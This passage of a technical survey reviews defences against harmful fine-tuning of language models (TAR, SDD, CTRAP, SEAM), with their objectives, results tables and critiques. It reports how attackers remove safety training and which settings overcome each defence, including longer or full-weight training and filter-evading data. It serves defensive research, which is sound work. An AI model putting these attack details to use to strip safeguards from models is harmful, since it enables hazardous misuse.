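MLAC rewards a high loss on harmful data. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this on a language model, the loss rose sharply during the first few steps of the simulated attack and then quickly fell. A brief spike like this can raise the average loss over the attack without stopping the attacker.

They replaced it with entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Llama-3's vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, so entropy peaks at $\ln(128{,}256) \approx 11.76$, when all of them are equally likely. TAR rewards high entropy on hazardous text at points throughout the simulated attack. By the end of TAR training, the simulated attacker made little progress at any of its 64 steps.

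For refusals, TAR uses a different loss, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which rewards a model for preferring one answer to another. Here it rewards the model for still preferring a refusal to a harmful answer after the simulated attack.

### The cost of two loops

The outer loop needs to know how changing the starting weights would change the result of the attack. For a single attack step $\theta' = \theta - \eta g_a(\theta)$, the chain rule gives

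$$\nabla_\theta L_{TR}(\theta') = (I - \eta H_a)\,\nabla L_{TR}\big|_{\theta'}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $H_a$ is the Hessian of the attacker's loss. An attack of 64 steps requires a product of 64 such matrices, each with eight billion rows. TAR replaces the whole product with $I$. It computes the gradient at the attacked weights and applies it directly to the original ones, ignoring the way a different start would bend the attacker's path.

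Even so, 750 outer updates with a 64-step attack each come to 48,000 simulated training steps. Tamirisa and colleagues saved time by treating intermediate points of one attack as shorter attacks and measuring the loss at only some of these points, such as every fourth. The training ran on eight 80 GB A100 GPUs.

### Reported results

Tamirisa and colleagues measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions that require expertise related to weapons or hacking. They attacked each biosecurity model in 26 ways and each chemical or cybersecurity model in 24, usually for 500 steps. For comparison, they adapted MLAC to language models.

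| Subject | Model | General knowledge before attack (%) | Hazardous knowledge before attack (%) | Hazardous knowledge after attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | Undefended | 67.3 | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| | MLAC, adapted | 49.1 | 31.2 | 50.6 |
| | TAR | 54.7 | 28.1 | 35.2 |
| Chemical security | Undefended | 68.2 | 47.8 | 47.8 |
| | MLAC, adapted | 47.8 | 29.9 | 33.6 |
| | TAR | 56.5 | 28.4 | 27.1 |
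| Cybersecurity | Undefended | 68.2 | 46.4 | 46.4 |
| | MLAC, adapted | 36.0 | 26.6 | 35.1 |
| | TAR | 60.7 | 23.6 | 28.6 |

Models trained with four methods that don't simulate attacks recovered hazardous biosecurity knowledge to between 61% and 66%, so TAR was a large advance in 2024. However, TAR also lowered general knowledge by 10.6 points on average. A smaller $\lambda_{TR}$ cut that loss in biosecurity from 12.6 points to 4.8, but hazardous knowledge after the attack rose from 35.2% to 39.9%. Harmless fine-tuning still worked in a small test, where training on economics texts raised accuracy on economics questions from 59.7% to 64.7%.

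TAR did much less to protect refusals. After five attacks that used 541 harmful conversations, jailbreak prompts succeeded an average of 63.9% of the time on the TAR model and 72.5% on the ordinary Llama model. This improvement of about nine points came with large drawbacks. Before any attack, jailbreak prompts worked 31.4% of the time on the TAR model, compared with 14.7% on the ordinary one. TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3.

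Tamirisa and colleagues corrected some of their early results. Because of a software bug, the attacks had presented their data only in orders that the simulated attacks had also used. After they fixed the bug, the attacker's loss stayed high for about 500 steps in all five repeats of one attack, then varied considerably up to step 1,000. Protection against LoRA and unfamiliar learning rates was also uneven. Other researchers found further failures when they trained for longer or changed the set-up.

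### Beyond the simulated steps

MLAC and TAR shape the model's behaviour at a limited number of simulated steps. Even if the harmful loss is high at step 64, the harmful gradient there can still be nonzero. If so, a small enough step 65 lowers the loss again, and the outer loop does not penalise this. Wang and colleagues' objection that harmful data remains useful to train on therefore applies directly.

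Simulating longer attacks helps. When Tamirisa and colleagues raised the number of simulated steps from 8 to 64, each increase kept the attacker's loss high for longer. But an attacker who wants ten times as many steps needs only one longer run, while a defender who matches them in TAR must lengthen all 750 simulated attacks, for a total of 480,000 steps.

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) analyses this gap for a defender who simulates $T_{train}$ steps against an attacker who takes $T_{test}$. For small learning rates, the relative error in the defender's gradient is at most about

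$$\eta\big(M_-T_{test} + M_+G\,(T_{test}-T_{train})\big)$$

$M_-$ and $M_+$ limit how fast the gradients of the harmful and safe losses can change, and $G$ limits how large the harmful gradient is relative to the safe one. The first term comes from replacing the product of matrices with $I$, and it remains even when the two lengths match. The second term comes from stopping the simulation too early. The full expression is an upper limit, so the actual error may be much smaller.

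The same work introduces PATCHER, which simulates 300 steps of an attack and reuses the resulting change in the weights for 1,000 defence updates, so the whole training needs fifteen simulated attacks, or 4,500 steps. With PATCHER, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights gave fully harmful answers to 18.2% of test prompts after a 2,000-step attack, compared with 56.0% after ordinary safety training. When the attack used harmful examples from an unfamiliar dataset, the figures were 71.4% and 76.1%. Simulating more than 300 steps brought diminishing gains, possibly because the real attacker's data changed the weights differently from the simulation.

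*CTRAP* (2025) gives another reason to expect relearning. Its argument is aimed at unlearning, which tries to suppress particular harmful knowledge, but it also applies to two-loop training. A capable model can use its general intelligence to learn the pattern in harmful examples, even if the defender has blocked the way it learned this before. On this view, a defence has to threaten that general intelligence.

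Under TAR, harmful fine-tuning already damaged the model to some extent, though not by design. Tamirisa and colleagues found that when hazardous knowledge stayed low after an attack, general knowledge was low as well. Some of TAR's near-chance scores may therefore reflect a broken model rather than a specific gap in its knowledge. The researchers considered this acceptable, since preserving general ability is the attacker's problem, but warned that honest users could damage their own models if hazardous text slipped into their data. CTRAP is designed to cause this kind of damage. It simulates a single harmful step and trains the model to collapse after it.

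## SDD and its unrelated answers to harmful prompts

A defender can also aim for collapse without simulating an attack. *SDD* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) proposes self-degraded defence, which changes only the training data. It teaches a model to reply to harmful prompts with good answers to unrelated questions, so a request for help with bullying a child might get a short biography of J.K. Rowling. An attacker who trains this model on harmful answers has to suppress the good ones, and Chen and colleagues argue that this ruins the model's general ability. Safety training usually aims for refusals, whereas this method has the weaker goal of preventing harmful answers, even if the model fails to produce them only because it has become incompetent.

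### Building the training set

The construction has three steps:

1. Take harmful prompts from BeaverTails, in equal numbers from each of 14 categories of harm. The finished set has 8,000 entries, or about 570 per category.
2. Give each prompt a random answer from Alpaca or from LIMA, a small collection of carefully chosen instructions and answers. The question that the answer originally belonged to plays no part.
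3. Compare each prompt with its new answer, using SentenceBERT, a model that turns a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. If the cosine similarity of the two lists is above a threshold, draw another answer.

Without the last step, a question about explosives could by bad luck get a relevant answer about chemistry.

The training is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on these pairs. Chen and colleagues ran it for 500 steps with 24 examples per step, which is one and a half passes through the data. TAR, by comparison, needs 48,000 simulated attack steps. A developer can apply SDD after pretraining, instruction training or reinforcement learning.

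SDD used a learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$. When Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) reimplemented the method in *TamperBench*, they found little defensive effect at that rate and used one forty times higher.

### The argument for damage

Chen and colleagues describe harmful fine-tuning as a contest between two answers to the same harmful prompt $x$: the attacker's answer $y_c$ and the answer $y_o$ that the model gave originally. They use the Bradley–Terry model, which turns two scores into the probability that one answer beats the other:

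$$p(y_c \succ y_o \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_c)}}{e^{r(x,y_c)} + e^{r(x,y_o)}}, \qquad r(x,y) = \log\frac{\pi_*(y\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the current model gives an answer, and $\pi_*$ is the probability under the ideal model the attacker is aiming for. The attacker maximises the left-hand side, and Chen and colleagues conclude that the probability of $y_o$ must fall. The attacker loses nothing of value when $y_o$ is a refusal, as it is in an ordinary chat model, but in an SDD model $y_o$ is a piece of good general writing.

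The algebra doesn't really support this. The term that supposedly falls, $\pi_*(y_o\mid x)$, belongs to a fixed target, so it cannot change during training. Because $\pi_\theta$ is in the denominator, the harmful answer's score rises when the current model becomes less likely to give it, which is the opposite of what an attacker wants.

The conclusion still holds for a single prompt, but for a simpler reason. The probabilities of all possible answers to a prompt add up to one, so if harmful training raises the probability of the harmful answer from 1% to 90%, all the other answers, including the unrelated one, can total only 10%.

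### From one prompt to another

General ability, however, depends on how a model answers other prompts. If an attack makes a model less likely to explain how to brew coffee when someone asks how to kill a person, it is not obvious why the model should also get worse at explaining it when someone asks about coffee.

Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, analysed how learning one example changes a model's predictions on others. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies this kind of analysis to the first token of an answer. When a model trains on answer $y$ to prompt $x$, its log-probabilities on another prompt $x'$ change by roughly

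$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot\mid x') \approx -\eta\; A(x')\; K(x',x)\; G(x,y)$$

$G$ is the push the training example gives to the model's raw token scores on $x$. $K$ measures how much a weight change that alters the scores on $x$ also alters those on $x'$, and $A$ converts the altered scores into log-probabilities. If $K$ is close to zero, training on $x$ has almost no effect on $x'$. SDD therefore needs a strong link between harmful and ordinary prompts, but Chen and colleagues did not measure its strength.

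One plausible explanation for the link is that a model uses the same weights to answer harmful prompts with good general text as it does to answer ordinary questions. Harmful training would then disturb those weights. Zloczower and colleagues similarly describe SDD as a trap in which the attacker must undo a learned response to harmful prompts and damages instruction-following in the process.

But a strong link could also help the attacker. Harmful answers respond to the question, unlike SDD's unrelated answers, so fine-tuning a model on them might well improve its replies to ordinary prompts.

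*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes a "squeezing effect" in training methods that explicitly push down the probability of a rejected answer. These methods can also lower the probability of the preferred answer and make the model repeat itself. The standard attack is ordinary supervised training on harmful answers, which has no term for pushing down a rejected answer, so the squeezing effect can't easily explain a collapse under that attack.

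Chen and colleagues also assume that an attack teaches the model to give harmful answers only to prompts in the attacker's data, while the loss of good answers extends to harmful prompts it has never seen. They don't explain why only the loss should spread. In experiments by Qi and colleagues, ten examples made models comply with harmful requests across eleven categories, which suggests that compliance spreads very easily.

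### What the theorems prove

The paper also offers two theorems about a much simpler model, which it borrows from *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization* (2023), a study of why combining models helps them cope with unfamiliar data. This model consists of a selector that switches features on or off and a linear classifier that uses the selected ones. Invariant features always predict the right label, and spurious features do so only some of the time. The proofs rest on three assumptions:

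- The features contain little noise.
- Their average directions are at right angles to one another.
- The attacked model is a weighted average of the original model and a nearly optimal model for the attacker's task.

The first theorem puts an upper limit on how well the attacked model can do at giving safe answers. Chen and colleagues use it to explain why ordinary safety training fails. The theorem behind SDD says that, for some numbers of features, the attacked model is worse than the original at general tasks. Write $\bar n_v$ and $\bar n_s$ for the numbers of invariant and spurious features in the original model, $n_v^*$ and $n_s^*$ for those in the nearly optimal harmful model, and $p$ for the probability that a spurious feature gets scrambled. If the two models share no features, accuracy is certain to fall when

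$$\frac{(1-p)(\bar n_s + n_s^*) + \bar n_v + n_v^*}{\sqrt{\bar n_s + n_s^*}} < \frac{(1-p)\,\bar n_s + \bar n_v}{\sqrt{\bar n_s}}$$

Suppose the original model has ten invariant features and one spurious one, the harmful model has one invariant feature and eight spurious ones, and $p = 0.5$. The left side is about 5.2 and the right side is 10.5, so the condition holds. The published proof ends with a stricter inequality that no possible numbers of features satisfy, but the example shows that the theorem is true without it.

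The theoretical argument for SDD shows that averaging a good model with a worse one can produce a worse one. It doesn't depend on the unrelated answers. An undefended chat model seems to meet the argument's condition equally well, yet Wang and colleagues found that harmful training reduced such a model's capability by less than two points. The evidence for SDD therefore has to come from experiments.

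### Harmfulness after an attack

Chen and colleagues attacked Llama2-7b, which has only been pretrained, and its chat version, using 10, 50 or 100 harmful examples. They scored the answers with Qi and colleagues' GPT-4 judge. The table gives the average rating, from 1 to 5, with the harmfulness rate (the percentage of answers rated 5) in brackets. SimPO is a general method for training models on preferences, and Booster is a resistance defence.

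| Model | Method | Before attack | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7b | Undefended | 3.17 (26.7%) | 3.97 (56.7%) | 3.63 (46.7%) | 3.38 (43.3%) |
| | Booster | 1.26 (0%) | 4.13 (66.7%) | 4.17 (60.0%) | 3.86 (53.3%) |
| | SDD | 2.39 (15.1%) | 2.66 (15.1%) | 2.67 (21.2%) | 2.97 (18.1%) |
| Llama2-7b-chat | Undefended | 1.06 (0.3%) | 3.58 (50.0%) | 4.52 (80.3%) | 4.54 (80.0%) |
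| | SimPO | 1.01 (0%) | 1.14 (3.9%) | 1.77 (12.7%) | 3.02 (34.2%) |
| | TAR | 1.26 (3.3%) | 4.30 (56.7%) | 3.70 (33.3%) | 4.30 (60.0%) |
| | SDD | 2.14 (0%) | 2.14 (0%) | 2.57 (0%) | 1.57 (0%) |

The SDD chat model's harmfulness rates are all zero, but Chen and colleagues point out that a rate of zero does not mean an absence of harmful answers. The rate counts only answers that the judge scores 5, and under the rules that Qi and colleagues wrote for the judge, an answer gets a 5 only if it carries out the forbidden request "without any deviation". After 50 examples, the average score was 2.57. Since no answer got a 5, at least 28% of the answers must have got a 3 or a 4.

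Even so, the difference from the undefended chat model is large at every attack size. SimPO had a better average score after 10 and 50 examples, but SDD was clearly ahead after 100. Results on the pretrained model are less certain. All four of SDD's rates on that model are multiples of 1/33, which suggests that the judge rated only about 33 answers each time, so the gap between 15.1% and 18.1% would be one answer.

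In another experiment, Chen and colleagues used 500 samples for the defence and report that it still worked against attackers with twenty times as much data. They saw similar protection on Phi-2, which has 2.7 billion weights, and GLM-3, which has 6 billion. The largest model they could train with the resources they had was seven billion weights.

### General ability after an attack

To test whether harmful fine-tuning degraded the model, the SDD researchers fine-tuned it on AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions and answers. For comparison, they fine-tuned it on ShareGPT, a collection of ordinary chatbot conversations. They then measured accuracy on MMLU and on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions.

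| Model | Version | MMLU (%) | OpenBookQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7b | Original | 38.87 | 31.40 |
| | SDD | 45.78 | 31.80 |
| | SDD after benign training | 45.93 | 32.60 |
| | SDD after harmful training | 25.79 | 13.40 |
| Llama2-7b-chat | Original | 46.35 | 33.40 |
| | SDD | 47.04 | 33.00 |
| | SDD after benign training | 49.14 | 35.00 |
| | SDD after harmful training | 29.33 | 13.80 |

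These are the results a self-destruction defence should produce. SDD barely lowers the model's scores before an attack, benign training slightly improves them, and harmful training brings the MMLU score to within a few points of guessing. The OpenBookQA score ends up well below the 25% expected from random choices. That can happen when a test treats the option the model finds most probable as its answer, since a damaged model may consistently prefer the wrong kind of phrase.

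The table doesn't include an undefended model after the same harmful training, so it doesn't show how much of the fall from 47.04% to 29.33% comes from SDD. Other studies differ on whether harmful training alone reduces capability. Lermen and colleagues report in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training from Llama 2-Chat 70B* that their attacked models kept their helpful capabilities. But Hossain and colleagues found that full fine-tuning with the most harmful settings could cut an undefended Qwen3-8B's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, from 59% to 18%. A fall as large as the one Chen and colleagues saw can therefore happen without any defence.

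In the paper's sample answers, the SDD model still gave irrelevant replies to simple harmful requests after harmful training, and it failed at harder requests that need general skill. If the attack worked by suppressing the irrelevant replies, they should have become rare. Because they did not, the samples suggest that SDD partly resists harmful training, at least for simple requests, and that collapse does not fully explain the low harmfulness scores.

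A model trained with Hossain and colleagues' version of SDD withstood fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, and its general ability fell after 50 and 100 examples. This version gave little protection once attackers tuned their settings. Zloczower and colleagues saw harmfulness rise in all their longer attacks on SDD models.

### Irrelevant answers in the released model

SDD also changes how the model behaves for people who never fine-tune it. The original chat model refused harmful requests and had an average harmfulness score of 1.06. After SDD training, but before any attack, the average was 2.14. The judge may just be marking unrelated text less favourably than a refusal, but the change also makes the model's answers less clear to users. They can tell from a refusal that the model understood the request and won't help, whereas an unrelated answer, such as a biography of a novelist, looks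 like a malfunction.

This matters more in some of the 14 categories, such as self-harm, where a good reply might direct the person to help, and controversial topics and politics, where harmful and legitimate questions can look much alike. MMLU and OpenBookQA would not show whether SDD had made the model evasive about legitimate questions of this kind.

Chen and colleagues address the missing refusals with a variant, SDD_reject. It begins every unrelated answer in the training data with "I refuse to answer your question for responsible and ethical reasons," followed by a warning that the answer below is irrational. With GPT-4 as the judge, this model explicitly refused harmful requests more often than either the plain SDD model or the original, and it stayed about as harmless as plain SDD after harmful training. Chen and colleagues concede that a person would not decline a request by refusing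 and then adding irrelevant text.

SDD_reject's success is hard to explain with their theory. An attacker's answer differs from the model's own from the first word. In plain SDD, training on the attacker's answer makes the first word of a good ordinary answer less likely, but in SDD_reject it makes the first word of a refusal less likely, as it would in any safety-trained chat model. If the damage comes from suppressing good answers, SDD_reject should protect the model less well. Measuring the SDD_reject model's general ability after an attack would help settle the question, but Chen and colleagues report only its harmlessness and how often it refuses.

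## CTRAP and its simulated harmful step

SDD is meant to cause collapse indirectly, by making an attacker suppress good answers, whereas CTRAP, short for collapse trap, trains for it directly. While preparing the model, the defender simulates one step of harmful fine-tuning and adjusts the weights so that, after that step, the model would tend to output "error" whatever the prompt. Biao Yi, who also led the work on SafeGrad, and several colleagues released *CTRAP* as a preprint in May 2025 and published a corrected version at ACL, a computational linguistics conference, in July 2026.

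### The case against selective unlearning

The *CTRAP* researchers doubted that removing only harmful knowledge could stop an attacker, so they began by testing two unlearning methods, NPO and RepNoise.

The simplest way to unlearn a text is gradient ascent, which runs training backwards and raises the loss on that text. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, found that this soon ruins the whole model. The loss has no upper limit, so the steps keep pushing after the model has forgotten the text, and the output turns to gibberish. They named this "catastrophic collapse" and designed NPO to avoid it. NPO multiplies each example's gradient by

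$$W = \frac{2\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^\beta}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^\beta + \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^\beta}$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the current model gives to the unwanted answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under the starting model, and $\beta$ is a setting. $W$ begins at 1. With $\beta = 1$, it falls to about 0.02 once the answer is a hundred times less likely than under the starting model, so the example almost stops affecting the weights. CTRAP aims to cause the kind of collapse that NPO was designed to prevent.

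RepNoise, from *Representation Noising* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024), trains a model with one loss that combines three goals: keep the model good at harmless text, make harmful answers less likely, and push its internal activity on harmful text towards random noise. The researchers fine-tuned a defended Llama-2-7b-chat on 10,000 harmful examples. A classifier then rated the average harmfulness of its answers at 0.12 on a scale of 0 to 1, compared with 0.74 for the undefended model. The researchers reported that higher learning rates, more data or a different harmful dataset could defeat RepNoise.

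The CTRAP preprint tested NPO and RepNoise by applying each to Llama-2-7b and then fine-tuning the model on 500 harmful examples. At first, the defended models had a higher harmful loss than an undefended model and gave fewer harmful answers. But their loss fell just as fast, and after about 400 steps it had reached the undefended model's level on both the training examples and unseen harmful ones. In the full results for an attack of this size, a moderation model flagged 53.4% of the RepNoise model's answers as harmful, 44.2% of the NPO model's and 52.6% of the undefended model's.

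The researchers attribute the failure to the model's general ability to learn, which unlearning leaves intact. The curves fit this explanation, but they would look much the same if the two methods had only hidden the harmful knowledge without removing it. The RepNoise result is far worse than the one Rosati and colleagues reported, and differences in implementation may explain part of the gap. The preprint's formula for RepNoise replaces plain gradient ascent with a term that resembles NPO's, and Rosati and colleagues found their method sensitive to its settings. The experiment is therefore good evidence that these versions of unlearning fail under a modest attack, but weaker evidence that selective unlearning can't work at all.

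### A loss for collapse

To threaten general ability, CTRAP needs a number that describes how far a model has collapsed, and uses this one:

$$\ell_C(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log p_\theta(e \mid x, y_{<t})$$

averaged over a set of ordinary conversations. Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is a good answer, $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before position $t$, and $e$ is one fixed token, in this case "error". At every position in the answer, the loss depends only on how likely the model thinks "error" is to come next. If that probability is 1% everywhere, the loss is 4.6, and at 90% it is 0.11. A low collapse loss therefore means a broken model.

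CTRAP concentrates the probability on one token for every kind of text, whereas TAR spread it over all tokens, and only on hazardous text.

The CTRAP paper argues that a model trained to predict the same token regardless of context must lose its grasp of language, because this task doesn't require understanding language. That doesn't follow from the loss alone. A network could lower its collapse loss just by adding a large constant to its raw score for "error". It would then output "error" repeatedly, but the relative probabilities of all the other tokens would stay the same, and the knowledge behind them would remain. A test would have to check how the model ranks the other tokens to show whether that knowledge was lost or only hidden. The paper reports harmfulness, collapse loss and sample answers after attacks, but no scores on general benchmarks such as MMLU.

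### One update, step by step

The full objective adds the collapse loss to ordinary safety training:

$$\min_\theta\; \ell_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\ell_C\big(\theta - \alpha\, g_a(\theta)\big)$$

The alignment loss $\ell_{\text{align}}$ covers 5,000 harmful prompts with refusals and 5,000 ordinary conversations from UltraChat, a public dataset. The collapse loss uses the same UltraChat conversations. The harmful gradient $g_a$ comes from another 5,000 harmful prompts with compliant answers, and $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ are both 0.1 by default. Each update goes as follows:

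1. Compute the harmful gradient $g_a$ at the current weights $\theta$.
2. Take a hypothetical step to $\theta' = \theta - \alpha g_a$, which is roughly where an attacker would push the model.
3. Measure the collapse loss at $\theta'$ and compute its gradient there.
4. Compute the gradient of the alignment loss at $\theta$, add $\lambda$ times the gradient from $\theta'$, and move $\theta$ against the sum. Then discard $\theta'$.

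Suppose one set of weights has an alignment loss of 1.00 and a collapse loss of 9 after the simulated step, while another has 1.05 and 2. If the collapse loss is weighted by 0.1, the totals are 1.90 and 1.25, so training moves the weights toward the second set. That model performs slightly worse, but it is much closer to collapse if someone trains it on harmful data.

An exact update would include a part that depends on the same compute-heavy Hessian as in TAR. *Booster* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) treats that part as constant, which leaves three gradient computations per update. CTRAP also needs three, so it presumably does the same. *Antibody* (2026) also measures a loss after a simulated harmful step, but it trains the model to refuse after that step.

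The first-order rule from the discussion of gradients shows what the trap changes. With $g_C$ for the gradient of the collapse loss at $\theta$,

$$\ell_C(\theta - \alpha g_a) \approx \ell_C(\theta) - \alpha\,(g_a\cdot g_C)$$

Training can make this quantity smaller in two ways. The first is the trap, which lines up the harmful gradient with the collapse gradient so that a step that teaches the model to comply also teaches it to output "error". The second is to lower $\ell_C(\theta)$, which would break the model before release. The alignment loss works against the second, because it rewards the correct next word in the same conversations where the collapse loss rewards "error". The released model still works because every update trains $\theta$ itself to converse and refuse, and trains for collapse only at $\theta'$, which nobody releases.

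However, this balance is not guaranteed, because the objective does not reward a high collapse loss at $\theta$ or after a step on benign data. The defender has to rely on the alignment loss to keep the collapse loss high at $\theta$, and on benign updates pointing in a different direction from harmful ones to keep it high after a benign step.

### Which way the collapse loss moves

The preprint and the published version differ on how collapse loss changes during an attack. In the preprint, the researchers write that it rises sharply under harmful fine-tuning and that this marks the activation of the trap. By their own formula, however, a rising collapse loss would mean that the model was moving away from collapse. They corrected the text and the caption in the ACL version, where collapse loss falls during harmful training, falls more slowly on mixed data and stays stable on benign data.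 An appendix still mistakenly describes CTRAP as optimising for "a high collapse loss" after the simulated step.

In the redrawn charts, the axis for both losses on benign data runs only from about 1.6 to 2.4. If the charts plot the loss as defined, the working model already gives "error" a typical probability of between 9% and 20% at each position in an ordinary answer. A normal chat model would give it a tiny probability. A model that gives "error" this much probability could still answer well if it always picked the most likely token, but it would be much closer to collapse than its normal behaviour suggests.

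On harmful data, the axis goes down to about 1, which corresponds to a probability of roughly 37%. The sample answers look consistent with this. Asked about swear words after an attack, the CTRAP model starts normally with "There are no" and then repeats "error" to the end.

### Results on three models

The researchers tested Gemma2-9B (Google), Llama2-7B (Meta) and Qwen2-7B (Alibaba). The attacker fine-tuned each model with LoRA for 20 epochs at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, using between 100 and 500 harmful examples. The harmfulness score is the percentage of 1,000 test prompts for which a moderation model flagged the prompt and answer together as harmful. "Undefended" models had ordinary safety training. Mixed data consisted of film reviews labelled by sentiment, with 5% to 25% harmful examples added.

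| Model | Defence | 100 examples | 300 examples | 500 examples | Average, fully harmful | Average, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B | Undefended | 7.1 | 43.8 | 65.5 | 39.4 | 16.2 |
| | NPO | 1.2 | 33.9 | 61.0 | 32.0 | 12.8 |
| | CTRAP | 2.7 | 2.5 | 11.3 | 5.2 | 2.1 |
| Llama2-7B | Undefended | 13.0 | 36.4 | 52.6 | 34.2 | 22.7 |
| | NPO | 1.3 | 19.8 | 44.2 | 20.7 | 11.2 |
| | CTRAP | 2.2 | 2.7 | 30.7 | 10.4 | 3.6 |
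| Qwen2-7B | Undefended | 6.1 | 21.7 | 36.7 | 22.4 | 15.4 |
| | NPO | 3.4 | 18.8 | 30.9 | 18.1 | 12.5 |
| | CTRAP | 1.3 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.3 |

The averages for fully harmful data cover all five attack sizes. CTRAP had by far the lowest average on every model. NPO did slightly better than CTRAP against 100 examples on Gemma2 and Llama2, but its protection weakened quickly as the number of examples grew. Booster did slightly better than CTRAP on Llama2 with mixed data (3.1% against 3.6%). With 500 purely harmful examples, though, the Booster model gave more harmful answers than the undefended one (68.4% against 52.6%).

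CTRAP's results at the largest attack sizes are worrying. If harmful training makes the model collapse progressively, more of it should produce more gibberish and fewer harmful answers. The harmfulness score stayed flat on Qwen2, but on Gemma2 it rose from 2.5% at 300 examples to 7.2% at 400 and 11.3% at 500, and on Llama2 it rose from 2.7% to 12.8% and then 30.7%. The moderation model sometimes marks nonsense as harmful because it isn't a refusal, so the researchers also scored the answers without their prompts. Llama2 still scored 23.0% at 500 examples, so a good share of its answers had recognisably harmful content and were not strings of "error".

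Perhaps the attack had moved the weights beyond the region that the simulated step prepared, and the model was recovering. The collapse-loss charts don't show whether this happened, because they stop at 500 steps, while 20 epochs on 500 examples in batches of ten take 1,000 steps.

At the smaller attack sizes, a low score could also mean that the model was still refusing. With 100 examples, even the undefended Gemma2 gave harmful answers to only 7.1% of prompts, so the attack gave the trap little to respond to. The mixed-data results are hard to interpret without the model's accuracy on film reviews after the same training. If that accuracy stayed high, CTRAP prevented harm without a collapse, but if it fell, a customer with a few harmful examples in an otherwise harmless dataset would have lost the use of the model.

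The corrections in the ACL version changed some of the comparisons but not CTRAP's main results. In the preprint, Vaccine, a resistance defence, had exactly the same scores as NPO on Gemma2 with mixed data. Vaccine's corrected average is 23.3%, worse than no defence.

### Unfamiliar data and benign training

For the ACL version, the researchers added two attacks using data unlike the BeaverTails examples used to build the trap. One used 100 harmful examples from Qi and colleagues. The other used 100 ordinary-looking Dolly instructions, which He and colleagues' method selected because their gradients resemble those of harmful examples. The table gives harmfulness in percent, as a range across the three undefended models and as an average for CTRAP. The last column gives the cosine similarity between each dataset's gradient and the BeaverTails harmful gradient.

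| Training data | Undefended | CTRAP | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, from Qi and colleagues | 9.4–21.8 | 2.1 | 0.64 |
| Ordinary-looking, from Dolly | 4.8–7.3 | 1.7 | 0.40 |
| Film reviews (benign) | – | – | 0.01 |

The cosines support the idea behind the method, since different harmful datasets push the weights in a broadly shared direction and sentiment labels push them elsewhere. But both attacks were weak, even against undefended models. The researchers call the Dolly attack adaptive, but its examples were selected to evade content filters, based on how closely they follow the harmful gradient, which is the direction CTRAP prepares for. An attack adapted to CTRAP would try to teach compliance while avoiding the collapse.

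The same cosines suggest a risk for honest users. The Dolly examples are harmless instructions, and a customer could innocently upload similar data. If the trap responds to the direction of training rather than its content, as the researchers argue, it should damage that customer's model too. They did not report a cosine for a general instruction set such as Alpaca, which would help show how common such data is.

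CTRAP did little harm on the benign tasks tested. Averaged over the three models, accuracy after fine-tuning was 93.7% on film reviews (93.0% without the defence), 84.9% on sorting news articles into four categories (85.6% without) and 40.7% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems (the same without). The GSM8K average combines a gain of three points on Gemma2 with a loss of three on Qwen2. It is still the most informative of the three results, because the other tasks need only a one-word answer, which a model could get right even after losing much of its fluency.

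### Settings and cost

CTRAP depends quite heavily on its two settings. The researchers varied each one on Llama2-7B, with 100 harmful examples in the attack, and measured harmfulness in percent:

| Setting | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated step size $\alpha$ | 12.2 | 8.4 | 2.2 | 10.8 | 10.5 |
| Weight of the collapse term $\lambda$ | 6.0 | 6.7 | 2.2 | 6.9 | 12.2 |

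The undefended model scores 13.0% in the same attack, so the worst settings give almost no protection. Accuracy on film reviews stays between 91% and 93% throughout, so a defender who checked only benign performance would not notice the failure.

A very small $\alpha$ probably fails because $\theta$ and $\theta'$ nearly coincide, and a model can hardly converse well at one and collapse at the other. With a very large $\alpha$, the simulated step may produce parameters that a real attack never would. The researchers note that a single default worked on all three models without retuning, but that default was the best of the values they tried against one small attack.

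Preparing a model with CTRAP took 8.18 hours, about 2.9 times as long as the 2.85 hours for ordinary safety training (the preprint gives 2.8 times). Peak memory rose from 35.75 to 42.47 gigabytes. The vendor prepares the model only once, and this adds no overhead to later fine-tuning.

### How narrow the tests were

The researchers' attacks all used LoRA at one low learning rate, with at most 500 harmful examples. This is reasonable for the setting they had in mind, a fine-tuning service that fixes the settings and limits uploads. Someone who has downloaded the weights can train all of them, at a higher rate and on far more data. The rising scores on Gemma2 and Llama2 suggest that more data alone might be enough to overcome CTRAP. When Zloczower and colleagues trained CTRAP models on 9,000 harmful examples for three epochs, harmfulness ended above its starting level in every run.

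The researchers also leave open whether an attacker can reverse the collapse. If the model's "error" output mostly masks abilities it still has, a little more training on ordinary text might restore them.

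## SEAM and its opposed gradients

CTRAP trains a model to collapse after one simulated harmful step. SEAM, which Wang and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, doesn't simulate an attack at all. It adjusts the weights until the harmful and benign gradients point in opposing directions, so that a small step down the harmful loss is also a step up the benign loss. The full objective, which training makes as small as possible, has three terms:

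$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{unlearn}}(\theta) + \alpha\,L_{\text{refuse}}(\theta) + \beta\,\cos\big(g_a(\theta),\, g_b(\theta)\big)$$

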